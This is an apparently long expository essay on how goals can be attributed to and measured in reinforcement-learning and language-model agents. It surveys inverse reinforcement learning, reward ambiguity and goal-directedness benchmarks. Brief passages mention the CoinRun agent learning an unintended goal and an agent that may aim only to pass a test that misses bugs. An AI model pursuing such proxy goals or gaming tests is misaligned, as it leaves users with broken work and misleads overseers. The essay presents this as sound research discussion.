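Langosco's agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its actions. The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues in the *Croatian Journal of Philosophy* that this kind of training produces goals, while supervised learning, which gives a system the correct answer for each example, does not.

Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory of agency. A bird eats red pellets, finds them good, and learns to peck when its visual system registers red pellets. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because the bird learned it, and learned it partly because that visual state correlates with red pellets. A thermostat's response is not an action, because its makers built it in. Daniel Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, evolution or a designer set up the connection. Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument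 but admits that it needs more defense.

Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's theory counts too many things as goal-directed. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. It labels a panda because of an internal pattern that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learned to use that pattern for the same reason that the bird learned to use its visual state. AlexNet has a function, as a heart does, but it does not seem to pursue a goal.

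What AlexNet lacks, according to Butlin, is any sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. Its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action affects the next situation, and an action that earns nothing now may be the only way to earn a lot later. In one common method, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

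R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that opening a box gives 2 points, and opening a door gives none but leads to a room with a lever worth 10. All estimates start at 0, γ is .9, and the system corrects each error in full. The first time the system pulls the lever, its estimate for the lever rises to 10. The next time it opens the door, its estimate for the door becomes 0 + .9 × 10 = 9. It now prefers the door to the box because the door leads to the lever.

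But this system would fail Dickinson's devaluation test. If the lever became worthless, the estimate for the door would still be 9. Even after pulling the lever and getting nothing, the system would have to open the door again before that estimate fell. The rat with a stored value for pressing fails for the same reason. Butlin and Dickinson can both be right because they use "goal" for different things. Butlin is looking for a minimal kind of agency and finds it in how a system came to act as it does, whereas Dickinson asks what controls the action now.

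A system's history of learning may not determine which goal it has, either. In CoinRun, whenever the agent was rewarded during training, it had both got the coin and reached the end of the level. The designers meant to reward getting the coin, but their intention played no part in the adjustments to the network.

Language models have had both kinds of training. They first learn to predict existing text. As in AlexNet's training, each example comes with a correct answer, and the model's prediction does not change the next example. Developers then use reinforcement learning, often on tasks with many steps. When an agent edits a file during such a task, it changes what it will find when it runs the program. By Butlin's criterion, reinforcement learning is the more likely source of goals.

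### Devaluation for a language model

Outcome devaluation is not a standard test of language models, although it would be fairly easy to adapt. Telling an agent halfway through a task that nobody needs the result would be a flawed test, because an agent that stops may only be following what it takes to be an instruction. Adams and Dickinson devalued the food without teaching their rats anything about the lever, and a test for an agent should likewise devalue the outcome without telling the agent anything about the action that produces it.

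For example, an agent could learn to use two tools, one that fetches sales figures from a northern office and one that does so from a southern office. It would then read a memo reporting that the northern office had invented its figures, with no mention of the tools. In the test, it would have to choose between the tools without seeing what either returned. In other runs, the memo would be about the southern office instead. If the agent avoided the tool for whichever office the memo named, its choice would depend on what it expected the tool to return.

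An experimenter could also vary how often the agent had used each tool beforehand, to see whether practice made it less sensitive to the memo. Practice within a single task might have little effect even if practice during training had a large one, because only training changes the network. To test contingency, the experimenter would deliver the same figures whether or not the agent asked for them, and count how often it kept asking.

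## How much about an agent's goals can its behavior determine in principle?

In training, the CoinRun agent's behavior fitted two goals equally well. If a goal can be any utility function at all, then every agent is maximizing something, whatever it does. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for finding the function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action:

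U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the agent would do after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible. The method works equally well for a chess program and a robot that only spins in circles.

Shah was replying to the argument that a very capable AI should look like a maximizer of expected utility, because an agent that violates the axioms of expected utility theory sometimes ends up worse off than it needed to be. Many people think such maximizers are dangerous. But if every possible agent can look like a maximizer, we can't infer anything about what an agent will do from the fact that it looks like one.

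AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* disputes Shah's wider conclusion but accepts this point, using a utility function that ranks the observed history above all others. That function predicts nothing if events depart from that history. Shah's function still makes predictions in that case, but only because writing it down requires already knowing what the agent would do.

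### Caring only about how things end

The claim that an agent maximizes something becomes informative if we restrict what the agent can value. In *A simple toy coherence theorem*, value depends only on the world's final state. Under this restriction, some policies maximize only a function that values all final states equally.

Suppose an agent can move between rooms A, B and C at every step, and only the room it ends up in matters. If it always goes to A, it may value A most. If it instead always stays where it starts, each room must be worth at least as much as the other two, because the agent could have moved to either of them. All three rooms are therefore worth the same, and no preference among them explains why the agent stays put.

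This takes more than one run to discover, because someone who saw the agent stay in A only once could still say that it prefers A. The restriction may also exclude the right explanation. Perhaps somebody told the agent not to move, and it cares about obeying rather than where it ends up.

### Working backward from behavior to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the agent's current state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

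(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards as it does in Q-learning. P_π and P_a list the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that keeps following the policy. The inequality therefore requires that, in every state, the policy's action leads to states that are on average at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

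If an agent can always choose between a kitchen and a garage, and always chooses the kitchen, its behavior is optimal for any rewards where R(kitchen) ≥ R(garage). Rewards of 1 and 0, respectively, fit this condition, as do 10 and 9, or 0 and −50. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because no other choice would earn the agent more.

Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and suggested ways to choose among the many reward functions that fit, such as picking the one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, that rule assigns 1 to the kitchen and 0 to the garage. The convention is reasonable, but the agent would have behaved the same way with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5.

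### The same behavior from very different rewards

Some reward functions that look quite different produce the same best policy. Let Φ assign any number we like to each state, with 0 for states where the task ends. Then change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it never changes which policies are best, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022).

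For example, a robot at its base can go straight to a dock for 5 points, or go to a yard for no points and then to the dock for 10. Its task ends at the dock. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 4 for the base, −20 for the yard and 0 for the dock.

| | Original reward R | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base to dock | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |
| Base to yard | 0 | 0 − 18 − 4 = −22 |
| Yard to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 |
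| Total for going straight | 5 | 1 |
| Total for going by the yard | 0 + .9 × 10 = 9 | −22 + .9 × 30 = 5 |

Both totals fall by 4, the value of Φ at the base, so going by the yard is still 4 points better. The values of Φ along the way cancel out, because shaping adds back on leaving the yard whatever it subtracted on entering.

Someone who knew only R′ might say that the robot hates the yard and puts up with it for a large reward at the dock, while someone who knew only R would say that it doesn't mind the yard. Changing the layout would not settle which description is right. If the robot couldn't leave the yard, for instance, R′ would give it 2 points for every step it stayed there, and the trip would still be worth exactly 4 points less than under R. This kind of ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what a perfect maximizer will do.

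### A bad planner with the opposite goal

People are not perfect maximizers, and neither are AI agents. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore divide the explanation of behavior into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever procedure turns the reward function into a policy, including all its biases and mistakes:

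p(R) = π

An observer can learn an agent's policy π (how it acts) by watching it, but can't separately determine its reward function R (what it wants) or its planner p (how it turns wants into actions). For example, a chess player who wins nearly every game may want to win and be good at choosing moves, or may want to lose and be so bad at it that they nearly always win. The second explanation is absurd, but it fits the games equally well.

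A perfect maximizer of R always acts like a perfect minimizer of −R. If three actions earn 5, 2 and 1, the maximizer takes the first. Under −R they earn −5, −2 and −1, and the minimizer also takes the first. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that any reward function fits any behavior if we choose the planner to suit it. For example, the planner could ignore rewards and always produce the observed policy. In Shah's example, which also fits any behavior, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the agent does.

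Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not help us reject the idea that a winning chess player is trying to lose but keeps failing, though we would normally dismiss it as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Changing "maximize R" to "minimize −R" takes two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long.

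The planner that ignores rewards is nearly as cheap. Suppose the shortest program for any planner and reward function that produce the behavior is 1,000 lines long. We can run that program to get the policy, then add a few lines that set every reward to zero and output the policy anyway. This new explanation takes only slightly more than 1,000 lines, even if the original program worked by pursuing a sensible goal. (Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language that favors the sensible explanation. The argument assumes a language in which steps like these are short.)

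Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include facts like this. Even if the explanations were equally long, simplicity couldn't pick out the sensible one.

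### When the difference matters

The two explanations of the chess player predict the same moves in every game, so someone who only wants to predict the moves can ignore the problem. It matters more to a coach, who can't help without knowing what the player is trying to do.

The difference between two possible goals also matters if the agent's planning might improve. Suppose an AI agent leaves a serious bug in one of every ten programs it writes. It may be trying to write working programs and making mistakes, or it may be trying to write programs that pass a test, and the test may miss one bug in ten. If the agent got better at planning, it would leave fewer bugs in the first case but perhaps just as many in the second.

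Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still allows us to learn what someone wants if we add assumptions to what we observe. They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that observing behavior is not enough to establish them. People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what roughly rational behavior looks like. For example, if we assume that chess players usually choose moves that serve their goals, we can rule out the player who wants to lose.

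With an AI agent, researchers may have evidence besides behavior. Its developers know what they rewarded in training, although in CoinRun that was not enough to identify the agent's goal. Researchers can also look inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid toward a goal square. They used the model's internal activity to decode a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate location, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This makes it less likely that the model was choosing moves without regard to the goal, though a model may not use all the information that researchers can decode from it.

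### Choosing the mazes

If we assume that an agent is a perfect maximizer, we can learn a great deal about its goals by changing its surroundings. Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first concerns only the zero point and unit of the reward scale. An agent with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states behaves just like one with rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. No experiment can tell these agents apart, but the difference doesn't matter. No experiment can rule out a constant reward function either, since it fits all behavior. The second kind comes from having watched the agent in too few environments.

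In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, passing through another square y on some of its routes. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y is too, but less so. After the walls are moved, the agent's behavior in one new maze shows that y is rewarding. In another, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a fifth, y must be worth at least .8⁷, or about 21 percent, as much as x.

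An experimenter who could rearrange the world at will could use Amin and Singh's method to measure every reward. The agent first chooses between pairs of states, many pairs at once, until the experimenter can identify the best state and the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst.

Suppose the best state is worth 1, the worst 0, and a third .3. An agent in the third state will take a gamble that gives it a 50 percent chance of the best state and otherwise the worst. It will refuse the gamble if the chance is 25 percent and take it if the chance is 37.5 percent. The experimenter can infer from these choices that the state is worth between .25 and .375, and each further environment halves that range. The experimenter can do this for all states at the same time, so 1,000 states would take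 only about 30 environments: ten to find the best, ten to find the worst, and ten to measure the rest to within about a thousandth.

This is much like finding the point where a dove is equally ready to eat and to drink, except that experimenters can't rearrange a dove's world so freely. Amin and Singh also simulated a more realistic case, in which the experimenter could only move walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was wrong by more than 5 points on at least one square. They did better with a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

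This depends on the agent behaving optimally in every new maze. A rat with a habit of turning left would keep turning left after the walls moved, and someone using the method would mistake the habit for a preference for whatever was on the left. Arghal and colleagues list several other conditions, including that the agent can see its whole environment, and think these are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

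### What stays ambiguous in one environment

Observers often cannot choose the environments in which an agent acts. Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited data of different kinds could reveal about a reward function in a single environment.

Surprisingly, mistakes can help. A perfect maximizer that likes tea better than coffee always chooses tea, whether it likes tea slightly better or much better. Now suppose that an agent makes fewer mistakes when they cost more, and chooses the better of two options with probability

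1 / (1 + e^(−g))

where g is how much better that option is. If it chooses tea 73 percent of the time, tea is better by 1 unit, and if it chooses tea 95 percent of the time, by about 3. But these figures are only right if the agent's mistakes really follow this formula, and Skalse and colleagues note that people's rarely do.

A perfect maximizer's behavior reveals almost nothing about the rewards in places it never visits, except that going there would have been no better for the agent than what it did instead.

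Another ambiguity arises when actions have uncertain results. Suppose opening a door leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 10 for red and 0 for blue, and another gets the reverse. Opening the door is worth 5 on average to both, so both leave it closed if offered a sure 6 instead. If the chance of the red room rises to 90 percent, opening the door is worth 9 to the first agent and 1 to the second, so only the first opens it.

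Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, its new average reward could be any number without contradicting the old observations. The proof requires rewards that can depend on an action's actual outcome, as they do in this example.

Whether the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how we want to use the reward function. If we want a robot to copy an expert's work in the same factory, we can use any reward function that fits the expert's behavior, because the expert's policy is optimal under all of them. But if we use one of them to predict what the expert would do in a different factory, the prediction may be completely wrong.

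### Knowing the goal but not the beliefs

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer normally knows how the environment works and tries to infer the goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer could predict in the reverse situation, knowing exactly what the agent is trying to maximize but not what it believes would happen outside its training environment. They assume the agent is right about the effects of its actions within that environment.

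In their main example, an AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and tries to help as many patients as possible recover. Of every 100 patients, 40 have healthy blood pressure. All 40 recover with treatment 1, but only 20 of them recover with treatment 0. A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who all take a second drug that gives them healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose?

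The observer can't rule out either choice, even though treatment 1 looks better. The other 60 patients never had healthy blood pressure in training, so the data do not show how they would respond. The AI could believe that anywhere from none to all of them would recover with either treatment. In total, it could expect 40 to 100 recoveries with treatment 1 and 20 to 80 with treatment 0, so the advantage of treatment 1 could be anything from 40 − 80 = −40 to 100 − 20 = 80 patients.

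If 90 of the 100 patients had started with healthy blood pressure, and had responded to the treatments in the same proportions, the AI would expect at least 90 recoveries with treatment 1 and at most 55 with treatment 0, so it would have to choose treatment 1. In this example, the prediction becomes certain once more than two-thirds of the patients have healthy blood pressure in training. Bellot and colleagues give the general condition and show that watching an agent in several environments narrows the range. But if the AI learns only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, no amount of earlier behavior can rule out any choice.

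The range also widens if the AI has learned a slightly different goal. Suppose the AI counts as successes at least 90 percent of the cases the hospital counts as recoveries. The advantage of treatment 1 could then be as low as −64 patients instead of −40. If nothing connects the AI's idea of success with the hospital's, its past behavior does not limit its choice at all.

Some values are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI intends to be fair, meaning it expects that a person would have gotten the same result if they had belonged to a different group. They prove that any behavior is consistent both with an AI that believes it is perfectly fair and with one that believes it is far from fair.

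These are limits on what behavior can *prove*. They allow for any beliefs that fit the AI's training, even very strange ones, such as that all 60 of the other patients would suddenly stop responding to treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about what causes what can narrow the range, so an observer with good reasons for such assumptions can often predict more than the limits suggest.

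### One reward function or several variables?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that an agent has a reward function and asks which one. Miller's experiments asked whether one variable was enough.

A reward function can easily account for behavior that a single drive cannot, because it can depend on many variables. Miller's operated rats, for example, could be maximizing a reward that depends on food, effort and taste. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm could fit such a function to their behavior without any sign that a single hunger drive had failed to explain it.

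Something like a dissociation can still occur. Suppose a dove can go to a dish of grain or a dish of water, and that each dish has a fixed reward. In the morning the dove goes to the grain, so grain must be worth at least as much as water. After eating, it goes to the water, so water must be worth at least as much as grain. Only equal rewards fit both choices, and equal rewards would fit anything else the dove did.

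The usual remedy is to count the dove's food and water deficits as part of its state. A single reward function can then explain both choices, for example by giving more reward for reducing the larger deficit. But the researcher has to add the deficits, because the algorithm doesn't identify them as relevant. The evidence for adding them comes from experiments like those on hungry and thirsty doves.

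## How is goal-directedness measured in AI agents?

Any behavior fits some reward function, so several researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness itself, meaning how much reason there is to say that an agent is pursuing a particular goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as goal-directed toward something to the extent that we can predict its behavior by assuming it is trying to get that thing. This follows Dennett's view that attributing a goal is justified when it is useful.

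### Predicting a mouse

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor, with cheese equally likely to be at either end. The mouse knows where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The analyst chooses a utility function to test, such as 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

A perfect maximizer of this function would always go toward the cheese, but this mouse doesn't. The measure therefore allows for any level of competence:

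P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

When β is 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it goes toward the cheese more and more reliably. The analyst uses whichever β predicts the mouse best. Here that is about .69, which gives a probability of 80 percent. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

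(.8 ln .8 + .2 ln .2) − ln .5 = −.50 + .69 = .19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores 0. The maximum for ten such choices is 6.9, so scores from tasks of different lengths are not directly comparable.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores .69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that it would be easy to give such a mouse a negative score instead. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese but .69 for the goal of being at the left end. It gets the same scores whether it likes being there or just has a habit of turning left.

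The score also depends on which outcomes the utility function can include. If the utility function can depend on the agent's own actions, as Shah's does, any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would not be very informative.

A test of the measure used simulated agents that crossed a small grid to reach a goal beside a cliff. The goal's length varied from one to four squares across versions of the grid, and each agent followed the best policy for its version.

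| Length of the goal (squares) | Score for the agent's actual reward | Score for the best-fitting function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for the goal. The agents also headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the reward they were maximizing. The search for the best function doesn't always find it, which is why the second score in the top row is lower than the first. An analyst who trusted the highest score would have attributed too narrow a goal to the agents whose goals covered many squares.

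### Models that stop measuring too soon

A mouse may also get a low score because it has a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate ability from effort. They gave language models a goal and compared how well each model did with how well it could have done if it had fully used the abilities it showed in simpler tasks:

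goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they are poor, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The tasks used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings had a typical error of about 10 percent. In separate runs, the researchers tested how well the model could measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made the same errors and always used the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

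In an invented example, random pairs of blocks average 15 centimeters, the simulated builder averages 17, and the model averages 16. The model's score is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

In another task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a harder version, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and unrelated passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined everything, starting with measuring the blocks.

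Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of a full score on at least some tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built without doing so.

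To test whether the models coped badly with longer conversations, the researchers led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to do the whole task on their own, so length was not the main problem.

A low score could still reflect a competing goal. If developers trained these models to keep their answers short, a model that measures each block once may be sacrificing accuracy for brevity, much as the gull stops flying to the rubbish dump when the trip gets too long. Everitt and colleagues note that they measured only how well the models pursued the goal in the prompt.

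The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. If the model in the invented example measured carelessly even when measuring was its only task, the simulated builder might average only 16.5 centimeters, and the model's score would rise from .5 to .67 because the researchers had underestimated its ability.

Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse ones when they told it that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its abilities.

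### Turning the maze around

Arghal and colleagues changed the layout of a task to see whether an agent would still pursue the goal. Their agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI. It received a whole grid as text, with symbols for walls, its own position and the goal, and chose one step at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and checked each step against the shortest paths.

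About 97 percent of the agent's steps were optimal on grids 7 squares wide, compared with 79 percent on grids 15 squares wide. All its steps were optimal on grids without obstacles, but only 67 percent were on the most maze-like ones. These declines are hard to interpret because even an agent that wants to reach the goal will make more mistakes in a harder maze.

The researchers therefore changed the layout without changing the difficulty. They mirrored each grid, rotated it 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the agent's performance. An agent that always ran right, like the one in CoinRun, could not have performed this well.

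The test might have missed a weaker habit, though. Suppose the agent slightly favored moving right, and the goal was to its right in half the original grids and to its left in the other half. Mirroring would make half the grids harder for it and half easier, leaving the average unchanged. Comparing only the grids where the goal started on the right with their mirror images would be more likely to expose such a habit.

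### A key with no door

Some grids contained a locked door and a key. When the door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key.

The effect behind the second figure is smaller than it sounds. The goal explains most of what the agent did, and the key explains much of the rest. About 97 percent of the moves in these grids were optimal, and the agent reached the goal in almost 99 percent of runs. Moves toward the key that took the agent off the shortest path made up only about 2 percent of all moves.

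In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs. We would expect about 50 percent if it had no interest in the key and no other reason to prefer one path. It reached the goal in 71 percent of runs, compared with 76 percent in matching grids without a key, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

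Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games. Another possible cause is the prompt, which explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. If the agent stopped going for the key when the test was repeated without this explanation, we would have less reason to think that it is attracted to keys in general.

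### What probes can read

The researchers used probes to decode the rough map of the grid from the model. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. These probes predicted whether each square of the grid was a wall, an open space, the goal or the agent.

The better type of probe was correct about 70 percent of the time. It often marked several squares around the goal as the goal, but its top prediction was on average less than two steps from the goal, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned about its move, the accuracy of decoding this map fell from 75 to 60 percent, while the accuracy of decoding the next move rose from about 42 to 66 percent.

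Arghal and colleagues then found that 58 percent of the model's wrong moves on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They took this as a sign that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. That may be right, but the figure needs a baseline. The model had only four possible moves, and two of them were often equally good, so a wrong move would sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, since about 87 percent were optimal on the real grid and 82.5 percent on the decoded map.

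An accurate probe may find information that is left over from earlier processing and that the model doesn't use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. The probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with what it predicts. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe for grammatical categories that works mainly by recognizing particular words.

One way to test whether a network uses the information a probe can read is to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) reports this test on a network that counts objects in pictures. In the last layers, probes could read the total from the activations representing the objects with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different total did not change the network's answer. In the middle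 layers, the same replacement changed the answer, even though probes read the total poorly there.

In a similar test, Arghal and colleagues took activations from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else and copied them into the original run. Copying one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but this is almost the same as giving the model a different grid, because it replaces every layer's activations for the text of the grid. The experiment therefore does not show that the model chose its moves using the map that the probes decoded.

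*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that a model uses the goals it encodes. The researchers gave a code-writing model lists of small tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They examined its attention heads, components that bring information from earlier text to the point where the model is writing, and found 122 whose output indicated which task the model would do next. They then copied this output from just before the model began a task in Python into its processing of an unfinished program in another language, C++. The model carried out the same task in C++ 96 percent of the time.

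This is closer to goal-directedness in the strong sense, because something inside the model both indicates what the model will do and causes it to do so. But what the researchers copied may represent an operation to perform rather than an outcome to bring about. The list of tasks was also in the model's input, and further experiments suggested that the model kept rereading the list instead of maintaining a goal internally. Sen Sharma and colleagues add that models of this size do not reliably persist when they meet obstacles, and persistence was one of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness.

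### Does the mouse want this piece of cheese?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that we can describe any goal more or less specifically. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that will stop its hunger.

This is a problem for MacDermott's measure. If every run includes only the same piece of cheese, all three descriptions predict the same behavior and get the same score. An experimenter can offer crackers in some runs, but somebody can always think of a finer distinction. Suppose also that the mouse must open a box to get the cheese, and that its actions affect its chance of getting the cheese only through opening the box. MacDermott and colleagues proved that in such cases the best score for the box is at least as high as the best score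 for the cheese. We could not conclude from their measure alone that the mouse cares about the cheese and not the box.

The problem is smaller for the other two studies because the researchers told the models what to do, but they still had to decide what counts as success. Everitt and colleagues will give a low score to a model that aims only for a tower that is almost the tallest possible, however hard it worked to build one. The agent in the grid with the useless key did very well if its goal was to reach the square, but less well if its goal was to take the shortest route there.

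Rajcic and Søgaard also consider goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese, a mouse that searches everywhere for it does no better than one that wanders about. MacDermott's measure gives both mice 0, which is reasonable if 0 means no evidence of a goal, but wrong if it means no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that accounting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, might help here. But if an agent using its full abilities would get the same result as one acting at random, Everitt's formula divides zero by zero. Counting optimal steps in Arghal's grids would also fail if walls sealed off the goal, because every move would be equally good.

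In all these cases, the experimenter could measure what the agent does to find the goal instead of whether it gets closer to it. Psychologists have similarly tested people's persistence with unsolvable anagrams. Probes might also help if they could decode where the agent expects the goal to be, and if the agent uses that information.

The last difficulty is measuring goal-directedness when several agents interact. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it. It may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To predict a mouse's behavior from its goal, we now need to know what it expects the other mouse to do, which may depend on what the other mouse expects of it. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. An experimenter could replace the second mouse with a robot that follows a fixed rule, but the first mouse's score might not hold against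 a rival that adapts. None of the three studies tested agents that had to respond to each other, so this objection applies to all of them.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers set during training. The classifier did no better than chance. But a network's weights determine what it does, so they must contain information about the task, even if this classifier could not find it. Arghal and Sen Sharma read activations, which may be easier to interpret than weights.

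These objections show that a goal-directedness score depends on the researcher's choices, including which outcomes to consider and where to test the agent. Once those choices are fixed, the score of .19 is as objective as any other statistic about the mouse, but it may not apply to a different corridor.

### One mouse, two scores

MacDermott's measure gives an agent a separate score for each utility function, but it uses a single β for all of the agent's choices. Suppose a second mouse always goes toward the cheese when it is on the left, but only 60 percent of the time when it is on the right. Overall it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, so it gets the same score as the first mouse, .19.

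If the experimenter now always puts the cheese on the right, the first mouse still scores .19, assuming it was equally reliable on both sides, but the second scores only .02. To predict the second mouse's score, we need to know how reliable it is on each side, which an analyst could measure by calculating a separate β for each side, or for each type of situation in a more complicated task.

Everitt and colleagues come closest to treating goal-directedness as a single quantity. They suggest that it is an intrinsic property of a model, partly because their four tasks ranked the models in roughly the same order. Two other tests gave similar rankings. One was how often a model measured a block when that was its only task, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as an exception. The other was whether a model rebuilt a collapsed tower, with the Gemini models as exceptions.

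Exceptions like these could show that one number is not enough. If one model reliably takes more measurements than another but gives up sooner when its tower falls, that is the same kind of reversal seen in the rats that ate more but pressed less. But taking more measurements may not always mean a model is more goal-directed, because some weaker models got stuck in loops and repeated the same action, which can look like persistence.

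An experimenter could also give one model different instructions and see whether the two measures change independently. If telling the model to be careful made it take more measurements but rebuild less, we would need at least two quantities to describe its goal-directedness. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) already divides goal-directed behavior into several components, including how well an agent carries out a goal, how resilient it is and how it adapts. Experiments could test whether these components rise and fall together.

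Agreement among the tasks would not settle the matter either, because Everitt's tasks all used the same simulated blocks and nearly the same action format. The models' rankings might partly reflect how well each model handles simulated blocks, much as Anderson's wheel scores seemed to reflect mostly how much each rat ran. Tests in a very different setting would help check this.

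## Do different measures of one value or tendency agree in language models?

Hinde tested the idea of a mobbing drive by measuring mobbing in several ways. Researchers can do the same with language models by measuring one tendency, such as caution, in several ways and checking whether the results agree. Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, since a model can fill in a questionnaire about itself.

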